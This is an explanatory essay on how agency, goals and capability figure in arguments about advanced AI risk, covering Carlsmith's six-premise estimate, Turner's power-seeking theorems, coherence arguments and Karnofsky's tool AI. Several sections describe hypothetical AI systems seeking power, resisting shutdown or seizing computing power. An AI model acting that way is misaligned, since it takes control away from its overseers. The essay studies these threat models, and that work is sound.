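# Agency, Intention and Cognitive Capacity in Concerns about Advanced AI

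## What agency, intention and cognitive capacity mean, and why the difference matters

"Advanced AI" loosely refers to computer systems that match or surpass people across a wide range of intellectual work. Concerns about these systems range from everyday misuse to a permanent loss of human control over the future. People with these concerns often disagree about what makes the systems dangerous. Some worry about systems that pursue goals and act on their own, while others worry about the systems' abilities, regardless of who uses them. A number of critics think it is a mistake to talk about an AI system wanting or intending anything.

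Two imaginary systems make the disagreement easier to see. The first, the answerer, gives the best answer anyone has seen when asked how a protein folds, where a bridge is weak or how a virus might spread faster. It then does nothing until somebody types another question. The second, the trader, is a mediocre program that writes passable emails and often misjudges a price, but it has a bank account, an internet connection and a standing instruction to make the balance grow, and it runs day and night without asking anyone. Similar systems exist. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, note that people do not usually class AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an agent, because it only predicts. They do count a robot vacuum cleaner as a low-grade agent if it learns the map of a room and starts itself up to check for dust.

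On the agency-centred view, the main danger lies in systems that pursue goals and act on their own, so the trader is the more worrying of the two because of what it would become with more ability. A system that keeps working at a goal has a reason to get round any obstacle, including its owners. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper that proposes a kind of AI without goals, argues that loss of control requires intelligence, room to act and goal-directedness together, and that removing any one of them would remove most of the risk. The catastrophes it describes result from systems working towards their goals and don't require malice.

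On the capacity-centred view, the main danger is what systems can do, whoever or whatever directs them. The answerer looks worse on this view, because a person who wants the virus to spread faster supplies the missing goal. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that people can do severe harm by misusing systems with little autonomy. *Superintelligent Agents* partly agrees, since someone could ask even a goalless system how to build a new weapon, and the paper leaves that danger to guardrails, security and law. However, Sienicki and Sienicki reject the simple inference that a more capable AI is more dangerous, and also consider what a system may do, who uses it and what safeguards surround it.

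### Ability, tendency and room to act

Much of this disagreement persists because people use terms loosely. Cognitive capacity is the ability to learn, represent, predict, reason and solve problems, regardless of what it is used for. A capability is narrower. It is what a system can do on a specified kind of task when asked. A propensity is what the system tends to do when it could do several things. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on testing for human-level general intelligence, counts a system's willingness to take risks and how well it fits human values as propensities. A locksmith, for example, may be able to open every door on a street but open only those of paying customers. A lock-picking test would measure the locksmith's skill, but not whether he would use it to steal.

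Affordances are the actions open to a system, such as using tools, going online or spending money. *Superintelligent Agents* gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who is awake but almost wholly paralysed, and says that this person has "zero affordances" and cannot act on the world, however intelligent. This slightly overstates the case, because many of these patients can still communicate with their eyes, and someone who can dictate a letter that way can change what other people do. *Superintelligent Agents* itself says that a system sealed inside a test computer keeps some affordances as long as it interacts with human operators. The answerer therefore has affordances too, through the people who read its answers.

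Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without human direction or approval. It depends on how people deploy the system as well as on the underlying model. A model that waits for questions in a chat window can run for hours once engineers add a scaffold, which is software that lets it act as an agent by giving it tools, memory and repeated turns. Because this complicates measurement, Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including the scaffold. They acknowledge the awkward result that adding tools can make a system count as more capable, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Regulators have adopted some of these distinctions. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code for AI developers requires them to examine propensities (such as a tendency to invent facts) and affordances as well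 as capabilities.

Goal-directedness is the tendency to prefer some outcomes and to use one's abilities to bring them about. *Superintelligent Agents* describes this more precisely as breaking a symmetry, meaning that a goal-directed system favours one state of its surroundings over another when nothing else separates them. A chess program prefers winning to losing. An image classifier trained only to report accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it does if its designers make it give one class double weight. Agency is the capacity to select and carry out actions towards a goal. It comes in degrees and has several dimensions, and people who use the word often have only one dimension in mind.

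### What makes something an agent

Philosophers have long tied agency to the mind. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes the standard view, on which an agent has internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that cause its intentional actions. An intention, in the plain sense, is a state in which someone acts for the sake of an outcome. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1957 that an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it in a particular sense, as a request for the agent's reasons. Donald Davidson held that a reason pairs a belief with a "pro-attitude", roughly a desire, and that the pair both makes sense of the action and causes it. For example, a woman opens a window because she wants fresh air and believes that opening it will let some in. If the wind blows the window open instead, fresh air still comes in, but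 no one has acted.

Some philosophers apply these terms to more than individual people. Christian List holds that an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to interact with the world on that basis. He finds all of these in firms, courts and governments. Manuel Velasquez objects that only individual persons literally have intentions, because only they have conscious minds for intentions to reside in. In his view, a corporation has intentions only "as if", by analogy or because it is legally convenient to treat it that way. That argument was about companies, but it applies to software with little change.

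The functional view has no mental requirement. In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed three criteria for agency, which Fourie quotes. Interactivity means that the agent and its environment act upon each other. Autonomy, in their usage, means that the agent can change its state other than as a direct response to interaction. Adaptability means that it can change the rules by which it changes state. The robot vacuum cleaner meets all three if they are read generously. The answerer, as described, meets only the first, since nothing in it changes between questions and its way of turning questions into answers stays fixed. The criteria do not mention goals. This is a serious gap for a dispute about what AI systems might pursue, because a system could alter itself and its own rules indefinitely without pursuing anything.

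In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung gives an account of agency with five dimensions, of which goal-directedness is the most basic. This account suits the dispute better than a yes-or-no test because it allows a system to be more of an agent in one respect and less in another. Applied to the two imaginary systems, it gives roughly the following results.

| Dimension | What it covers | The answerer | The trader |
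|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states and keeping to them when disturbed | Minimal at most | Clear: it works towards a larger balance |
| Autonomy | Starting activity unprompted; learning instead of relying on built-in knowledge | None between questions | Starts itself, learns little |
| Efficacy | Changing the world without someone else's help | None: a reader has to act | Some: it can pay for things |
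| Planning | Making long plans; a learned grasp of what is useful as a means | Can write excellent plans for others | Short-sighted |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs and reflecting on one's reasons | Open to dispute | None |

Dung's criteria for minimal goal-directedness are easy to meet. Bacteria meet them because they reliably avoid noxious substances. A pocket calculator does not, because it doesn't keep returning to any particular state, and saying that it "aims" at correct sums doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. For the higher grade of goal-directedness, a system must represent how valuable different outcomes are and, separately, which actions lead to them, and choose on that basis. Psychologists test for this in animals by making the outcome undesirable. A rat that presses a lever out of habit keeps pressing after the food has made it ill, while a rat that presses to get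 the food slows down.

The planning row shows a difficulty in Dung's account, which holds that a system must be at least minimally goal-directed to score above zero on the other four dimensions. If the answerer has no goal at all, it scores zero for planning, even though it might draft a better ten-year plan than any team of military planners. That score seems right as a measure of agency but quite wrong as a measure of danger, which is typical of how the two views differ.

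Researchers disagree about whether a language model has a goal even in the minimal sense. Dung thinks the best way to predict a sufficiently complex language model is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. *Superintelligent Agents* denies that a model trained only to match the distribution of human text is goal-directed, since it prefers no state of the world to any other. On its account, goals enter later, through further training on human feedback or through a scaffold. The disagreement is over what counts as a goal. Such a model has one if a goal can be any target that helps an observer predict the system, but not if a goal must concern how the world turns out. For questions of control, the second sense is the one that matters, because a system indifferent to the state of the world has no reason to interfere with it.

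Dung regards minimal goal-directedness as necessary for the risk that AI systems might seek power, and autonomy, efficacy and planning as contributing to it. It is unclear how intentionality affects this risk, since a system that can reflect on its goals and revise them may be harder to control, or may be less likely to seek power blindly. Dung also cautions that low autonomy and low efficacy do not make a system safe, because people can use it against others and it may do harm by deceiving those who act on what it says. This caution favours the capacity-centred view.

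### As-if intention

When Dung says that a bacterium "aims for" something, the phrase has a meaning that comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance towards a thing means treating it as having goals because this helps to predict, understand or control its behaviour. On this account, the description doesn't require any deeper mental state. Someone playing against a chess program does better by supposing that it wants the queen than by tracing its code. The pattern is really there in the moves, and an observer who missed it would predict them worse, so the description is not only a matter of the observer's taste.

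Much writing on AI risk says that AI systems "seek" or "try" to do things, usually without explaining what those words mean. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes that he uses them as shorthand for a mechanism, as when people speak of a plant seeking sunlight, and that they imply nothing about consciousness or human-like intent. The mechanism is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely. Rewards only adjust the network during training, but afterwards the system still behaves as if they were coming, which is why describing it in terms of goals predicts its behaviour. Saying that a system has this as-if intention is a claim about its behaviour and training. Whether AI systems have intentions in any fuller sense remains in dispute.

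The plant may be too modest a comparison. A plant bends towards a lamp as readily as towards the sun, but it will not get someone to remove a board that blocks the light. "Seeks" can describe a plant, a bacterium or a chess program, but they differ in how many kinds of obstacles their behaviour can overcome. An as-if description is more useful the wider the range of situations in which it predicts behaviour correctly. Researchers can test this, and later sections discuss experiments on whether a model intends harm.

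Critics make several arguments against talking about AI intentions. One comes from enactivism, a school that grounds agency in the organisation of living things. On its most widely used formulation, a system is an agent only if it sets its own boundaries, has norms that follow from the conditions of its own existence, and actively regulates its exchange with its surroundings. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros applied these conditions in 2025 and concluded that large language models are not agents. Nothing is at stake for a language model when its output is wrong, whereas a bacterium that swims the wrong way dies. Sienicki and Sienicki make the more practical argument that talk of desire, fear or resentment makes the danger seem to depend on a machine coming to hate people, which draws attention away from the objective it is pursuing and the actions open to it. Another concern is blame,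 which Bengio addresses by saying that the choice of words should not absolve developers of responsibility for what they build.

Even if the enactivist argument succeeds in showing that a language model has no stake of its own in anything, it doesn't settle what the model will do when someone connects it to a bank account. Someone who accepts the argument may still need a way to predict the model's next payment, and the intentional stance would remain the best one available.

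### Intelligence with goals and without

The word "intelligence" causes a further difficulty, since one well-known definition makes goals part of it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions that psychologists and others had given and boiled them down to a sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the sentence into a formula:

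$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π (pi) is the agent, which can be any rule that takes the history so far and gives the next action. The environment, μ (mu), is a rule that takes the history and returns an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which the total never exceeds 1. E is the set of all such environments that a computer could in principle simulate. The large sigma adds up the agent's results over all of them, and the sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

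The remaining term sets how much each environment counts. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all count equally. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. This weighting builds in Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, and rewards breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess superbly and could do nothing else, gets a very low score. A crude learner that keeps a table of how well each action has worked, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it gains a little in almost every environment. No program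 can compute K in general, so no one can calculate any agent's exact score, and the formula serves as a definition rather than a usable test.

A game from the same paper shows that a system's score under the formula depends on whether it pursues reward as well as on what it can work out. A player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which wins half the time. If each coin instead lands heads four times in five, a player who works this out guesses two and wins 64% of the rounds. Now imagine a system that works out the bias equally well but guesses at random because it has no tendency to pursue winning. It wins a third of the rounds, the same as a system that has learned nothing. A low score can therefore mean either that a system could not find the reward or that it did not pursue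 it, so the formula does not separate capability from propensity.

Legg and Hutter accepted this. They write that an agent could be intelligent in some abstract sense without any objective, but its intelligence would be unobservable and "of no practical consequence". That is reasonable for a system alone in its environment. The answerer becomes a counterexample once it has readers, because they can use its knowledge to pursue their own goals. The formula does allow answering questions well to count as a goal, with each correct answer treated as a reward. But then "achieving goals" covers everything from completing a sentence to running a company, and a high score no longer shows that a system pursues anything outside the conversation.

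Other definitions try to leave goals out. *Superintelligent Agents* defines intelligence as acquiring knowledge and using it to reason and make inferences, and treats wanting something and being able to act as separate properties. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as matching the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They test for it with ten equally weighted groups of abilities, including knowledge, reasoning and memory, taken from a leading theory of human intelligence. They leave out motor skills so that they can measure the mind apart from its sensors and limbs. Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties and treat propensities as a separate matter for evaluation. Their co-authors include Shane Legg, who nearly two decades earlier helped invent the formula that measures intelligence by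 adding up rewards.

Some accounts of cognitive capacity still refer to goals. Hendrycks and colleagues include planning, "devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal", as a part of reasoning. Burnell and colleagues include executive functions, which they describe as abilities that support goal-directed behaviour. Being able to serve a goal is different from having a goal of one's own, but a system with these abilities lacks little else that agency requires. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six kinds of definition, among them success at earning reward and skill at prediction. Chen prefers prediction but finds that it cannot explain how predictions connect with behaviour and its benefits. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately together with the ability to gain from the predictions, which implies that there is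 someone or something that gains.

Chai and Railton doubt that agency and cognitive capacity can develop separately. They argue that acting on an expectation is a kind of experiment, because the result may contradict the expectation and teach the agent something. In evolution, agency and intelligence developed together for this reason. Their example from AI is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and played better as its designers removed human input. If this pattern holds generally, developers who want more cognitive capacity will keep having reasons to train agents, whatever they think of the risks. However, the argument is about how a system acquires its ability, so it does not show that the system must remain an agent after training. AlphaFold suggests that a great deal of useful ability requires no action in the world.

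### Two theses about goals

The agency-centred view relies on two claims about what a highly intelligent agent would pursue. One is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in a 2012 paper, "The Superintelligent Will". According to this thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent seeks for its own sake. If that is correct, nobody can infer from a system's intelligence that it will care about justice or people.

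Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek some of the same things as means to those goals. These instrumental goals include staying in operation and gaining resources and control over one's surroundings, because each helps achieve almost any other goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), and Bostrom developed it in the same 2012 paper. Both theses describe systems that already have a final goal. How likely a given way of building AI is to produce such a system is a separate question.

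## Carlsmith's argument that planning agents, not capability alone, threaten human control

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) tries to estimate how likely people are to build such a system and then permanently lose control of it. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI risk. The report splits the case for catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability, so critics can identify which premise they doubt.

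Carlsmith's report argues that the threat to human control comes from agents that plan, not from capability alone. Contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to remove, but it doesn't work against the clean-up crew, as a planner with the wrong objective might. Carlsmith thinks people would usually notice and contain the harm from a system that doesn't seek power, because the system would not try to stop them.

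### Three conditions

The argument concerns systems that have all three of advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best people at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. A system can meet this condition and still be poor at everything else. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent what gaining or keeping power over people would achieve. Roughly, the system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people switching it off, and it would use these predictions in its plans.

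If a system lacked advanced capability, people could easily stop it from gaining power. A system that doesn't plan has no reason to seek power, and one without strategic awareness can't recognize that there is power to gain. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is a planner, but its model of the world covers only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request need not be a planner in Carlsmith's sense, because it may not be choosing its words to bring about any outcome.

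For Carlsmith, a system counts as a planner if we can predict its behaviour by treating it as one, so this is a case of as-if intention. The system need not plan all the time, have one simple goal or contain an explicit formula for what it values.

### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when designers did not intend it and it results from a problem with the system's objectives. Most misaligned behaviour would not threaten humanity. If a system that runs an electrical grid starts serving one town and neglecting another during storms, people suffer, but the system isn't seeking power. The premises therefore concern misaligned power-seeking specifically. They all refer to the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the probabilities can be multiplied.

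| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building systems that meet all three conditions becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building ones that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
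| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces how good the future could be | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives the third premise only a 40% probability because, although he expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any physically possible situation, building one that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet might be much easier. Training hard against any visible attempt to gain power could help a lot. He is also far from certain about the fifth premise, since a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and people would have strong reasons to respond to damage on that scale.

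The result depends heavily on the inputs. Someone who thinks events have since confirmed the first two premises can set both to 1, which gives 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. Someone who thinks specialised tools will do most of the work might cut the incentive premise from 80% to 20%, which lowers the original product to about 1.3%. Both figures are illustrations, not Carlsmith's estimates. They also hold the other premises fixed, though evidence that changes one would probably change others. For example, a person who has watched companies deploy thousands of agents has also learned something about how well training restrains them.

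Carlsmith's 1.3% estimate excludes catastrophes from misuse, which are the main concern on the capacity-centred view. Carlsmith writes that it would be a substantial comfort to learn that planners are not uniquely useful. That news would be much less comforting to someone worried about engineered viruses.

Carlsmith's estimate has also changed since 2021. That year, pessimistic and optimistic values for the premises gave him results from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising the overall figure to more than 10%, but left the six original probabilities in the text. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, a post from November 2025, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. That figure has no end date and doesn't refer to the six premises, so it is not a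 direct update of the 5%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that his own numbers for the premises gave 3%, and later about 4%. His agreement with Carlsmith is weak evidence, since both used the same six premises. Carlsmith warns that a long chain of premises can push an estimate down, because people hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain.

### Why a planner would seek power

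Carlsmith's argument that AI systems may seek power starts from instrumental convergence, which he explains in terms of options. If a system prefers some outcomes to others, having more options makes it more likely that it can reach one it prefers. The usual instrumental goals, such as money and staying switched on, all give it more options.

A rudimentary version of this has already appeared in a game. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players to play hide-and-seek in a space with boxes and ramps they could move and lock in place. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders nevertheless learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, and then to take the ramps away before the seekers could use them to climb over. The result shows that players can learn the value of resources through trial and error, but Carlsmith notes that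 it isn't clear how much these players were planning.

Most people plan but don't try to take over the world. Carlsmith replies to this objection that their circumstances have a lot to do with it. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because for most of them the effort wouldn't be worth it, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Ethics also restrains people, but a machine may not have any.

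Carlsmith accepts that a capable planner with a bad objective might never seek power. The grid system could plan cleverly to send all the electricity to one town without considering plans that involve resisting its operators. Training might produce this habit, but it would have to make the system ignore a useful option it is well equipped to find, which Carlsmith calls "a delicate dance".

### The power-seeking theorems

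Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a mathematical version of the argument about options in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Their agent moves between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy is a rule that says what to do in every state. A policy is optimal if no other earns more reward in total. They measure the power of a state s by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

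$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

R(s) is the reward for being in the current state, and V* is the most total reward the agent can collect starting from that state. The discount rate γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) leaves only future rewards. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1, and 𝔼 averages the result over reward functions.

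A small decision tree shows why options matter. The agent chooses once between shutting down and staying on. If it stays on, it then chooses one of three end states, and that state lasts forever.

```
start ──┬── shut down ──> off
        └── stay on ────> A, B or C
```

Four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. In six of them, "off" gets the highest reward and a patient agent shuts down. In the other 18, A, B or C gets the highest reward, so the optimal policy is to stay on. Swapping the reward for "off" with that of A, B or C turns any arrangement that favours shutting down into one that favours staying on. If the rewards are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of ½ by the formula above, while the point where the agent can still choose between A, B and C has a power of ¾. If 99 end states replaced A, B and C, staying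 on would be optimal for 99% of the arrangements.

The general theorems replace the three end states with whole sets of possible futures. If the futures open from one state include a copy of those open from another, once some states have swapped labels, then the state with more futures has at least as much power under most reward functions. If the agent can reach these two sets of futures only through the two actions being compared, the action that keeps more futures open also tends to be optimal. "Most" here means that, for any starting set of beliefs about the rewards, if we shuffle which state gets which reward, the larger set comes out ahead in at least as many of the shuffled versions as the smaller one does.

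However, the theorems describe optimal policies, and training a neural network doesn't guarantee an optimal policy for any reward function. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli partly lifted this restriction in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Their result requires only that a decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that changing some setting, such as the reward function, would redirect it from one outcome to another. Many procedures that are well short of optimal meet this condition. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the result to trained systems, but predicts power-seeking only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". The theorems don't establish how far learned policies do this, which depends on training.

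The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a more basic problem with counting reward functions. An agent that values being off above everything else will shut down, however many shuffled versions of its values would favour staying on. The count matters only if training picks goals somewhat at random. Developers do not intend to pick goals that way, though they may not fully control the result.

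Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how one divides up the possibilities. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland contains more futures than the rest of the world, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. If real agents had such preferences, the problem would have an easy solution. But Thorstad suspects that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting as much the same, in which case we can't predict what agents will want by counting states. That seems right, and it suggests that the argument needs a reason to think AI systems will care about differences in the outside world.

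Power in the theorems also means something milder than power over people. It is the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humanity might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

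These criticisms are part of Thorstad's larger complaint that writers on AI risk move too easily from the claim that power would be useful to a system to the claim that the system will take it, however much that harms us. Thorstad would find money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. Premises 3 to 5 of Carlsmith's 2021 report cover this gap, and his probabilities for those three steps multiply to about 10%. Thorstad disputes whether the arguments for misalignment support even that much. He points out that many of the known examples of systems learning the wrong goal come from very simple programs, such as one that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. He also told the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone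 tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave good moral reasons. That shows the model could recognise the right answer, but it is much weaker evidence about what a model would do in the middle of a long task with tools, because recognising the right answer doesn't guarantee acting on it.

### Do coherence theorems put goals into capable systems?

One older argument is an attempt to derive goals directly from capability. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to a preferred drink, a seller can lead them round the circle for ever, collecting a penny each time. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms, one of which rules out such circles, acts as if maximising expected utility, that is, as if they gave every outcome a number and chose the action with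 the highest average, weighted by probability. Some writers on AI risk concluded that a highly capable system would not accept avoidable losses, so it would behave like a utility maximiser and therefore pursue goals.

The posts listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page include the main objections to this reasoning and several replies. Shah argued in 2018 that the conclusion is true of everything and therefore uninformative. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises expected utility perfectly if its utility function assigns 1 to the exact history of the world in which it twitches as it does, and 0 to every other history. Nobody can take a penny from it by offering swaps, but it still has no goal that would give it a reason to seek power.

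Defenders answer that the theorems would again rule out some behaviour if utility had to depend on something narrower than entire histories, such as how much money a system ends up with. Most behaviour would then fail the test, and a system that passed would look as if it were really pursuing money. This is correct, but it assumes that the system cares about outcomes of that kind, which the argument was supposed to establish. Katja Grace replied to Shah in 2021 with the more modest claim that a system with somewhat inconsistent preferences does worse by its own standards, so it has a reason to make them more consistent. On her account, this creates pressure towards goal-directed behaviour even if no theorem requires it. The pressure can act only on a system that already wants something, so it explains how weak goals might become firm but not where goals come from. Researchers can measure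 whether models do become more consistent as they improve.

In a 2023 post, *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley attacked an earlier step. He denies that any theorem shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk choosing a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another it could have followed. The weak point is the completeness axiom, which says that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Someone choosing between a career in law and one in music may have no preference without being exactly indifferent. If they were exactly indifferent, a small bonus on the lawyer's salary would settle the matter, and often it doesn't. Such a person might swap law with the bonus for music, then music for law without the bonus, and end up worse off. They can avoid this loss without having complete preferences if they never take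 an option that is worse than one they have already turned down.

Some commenters objected to the title, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does have implications for an agent that avoids certain mistakes. One wrote that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness. But the burden seems to fall on those who predict that capable systems will maximise utility. They have to explain why training would give these systems complete preferences, and why those preferences would be about the state of the world.

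Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on this dispute. In his report, he deliberately avoids assuming that planners maximise a utility function and looks for practical reasons to expect planning.

### Does planning come with capability?

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect AI systems that plan. People want the work that planners can do, which creates economic pressure to build them. With current methods, training a general planner may be the most efficient way to get a wide range of skills. Planning may also emerge without developers intending it, for instance in a system trained only to predict text, because planning helps with prediction. Carlsmith relies mostly on the first reason and is cautious about all three. He notes that the inference "people use ability Y for this task, so a machine will need Y" has a poor record. Self-driving cars, for example, got by with much less understanding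 of their surroundings than one might have expected.

A system can plan even if none of its components does so alone. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's job with several programs. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would find the plans legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of the programs is trying to raise the company's earnings, but the combined system is. Strategic awareness may be even harder to leave out, because a system that learns from vast amounts of internet text will learn how people switch computers off.

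In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith separated the ability to plan from behaviour driven by planning, which the earlier definition had kept together. The ability is part of cognitive capacity, and a system may have it without its behaviour being the product of planning. For behaviour to be driven by planning, the system must choose what it does by comparing the expected results. It must also stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and consider seizing power. It must care about consequences over a long enough period, since a system with a task due in ten minutes would gain little from stealing computing power. Carlsmith thought that AI agents in 2025 already met several of these conditions "at least in weak forms", but found it harder to say whether they considered seizing power or looked far enough ahead.

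Carlsmith also writes that his earlier work left instrumental convergence "too amorphous". For an AI to seize power, doing so has to look better to it, all things considered, than its best alternative; having some incentive to seek power is not enough. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system for $10 million and then live on the run. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how likely she is to succeed.

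Greater ability can change her decision even if her motives stay the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that her present life is worth 10 to her, the money 40, the lying and stealing −15, and failure −30. With an even chance of success, the theft is worth 0.5 × 25 − 0.5 × 30, or −2.5, which is less than 10, so she stays at her desk. If she becomes a much better hacker and her chance of success rises to 95%, the theft is worth about 22, so she attempts it.

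In this sense, capability can make up for weak motives. Carlsmith observes that in the classic arguments, a superintelligence is so far ahead of everyone else that it could take over easily and in many different ways. Such a system would have little to fear from failure and could look for a route that its scruples didn't rule out, so even a slight preference for having power might be enough. But it would still need that preference. If the $10 million is worth nothing to the employee, the theft is worth −15 even when she is certain to succeed, so becoming a better hacker would not lead her to attempt it.

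## Tool AI: the proposal to build intelligence that only advises

Carlsmith's argument suggests a remedy. If the danger comes from capable systems that plan and act, developers could build the capability and leave the acting to people. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, and called such a system a tool. His post explained why GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that hoped to make advanced AI safe by working out the right goals to give it. Karnofsky thought this plan was an enormous bet on an untested theory. He put the chance of disaster at more than 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked the goals first.

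His model for a safer system was Google Maps, which scores routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another, and nothing in its design would lead the program to trick anyone into following its advice.

As Karnofsky describes them, a tool and an agent both start by calculating, from a fixed set of data, which action would most increase some chosen quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely effects and some alternatives. A programmer who can separate the calculation from the action can therefore have the intelligence without the action. Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an oracle, which in the discussions he had seen was a system with its own goals that people confine to answering questions, and which might therefore have a reason to escape. A tool has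 no goals, and Karnofsky calls it "a category error" to describe one as wanting something. Scientist AI, a later proposal of this kind, also aims for intelligence without goals.

Some people told Karnofsky that a system must collect data, which is already a kind of action. He replied that a tool could report which data would help and why, and that its users could let it collect more by itself once its requests had proved sensible. Others expected someone to build an agent anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky answered that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to slow down for a theory of safe goals either, so the right protection was security against such people.

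### How advice can go wrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied that an instruction only to make suggestions is hard to turn into a program, though it is easy to give in English. A general adviser would need a model of the whole world, a way to search through more plans than it could ever check, a grasp of what its user wants and a way to explain its choice. Even explaining a chess move is hard, because Deep Blue's full answer to why someone should move a pawn would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a system proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, its users could not confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. They would have to trust the advice, so their approval would add little safety. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion page for this part of the post, imagined a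 program that offers a plan for peace on earth and a user who presses Enter, with only crickets left two years later.

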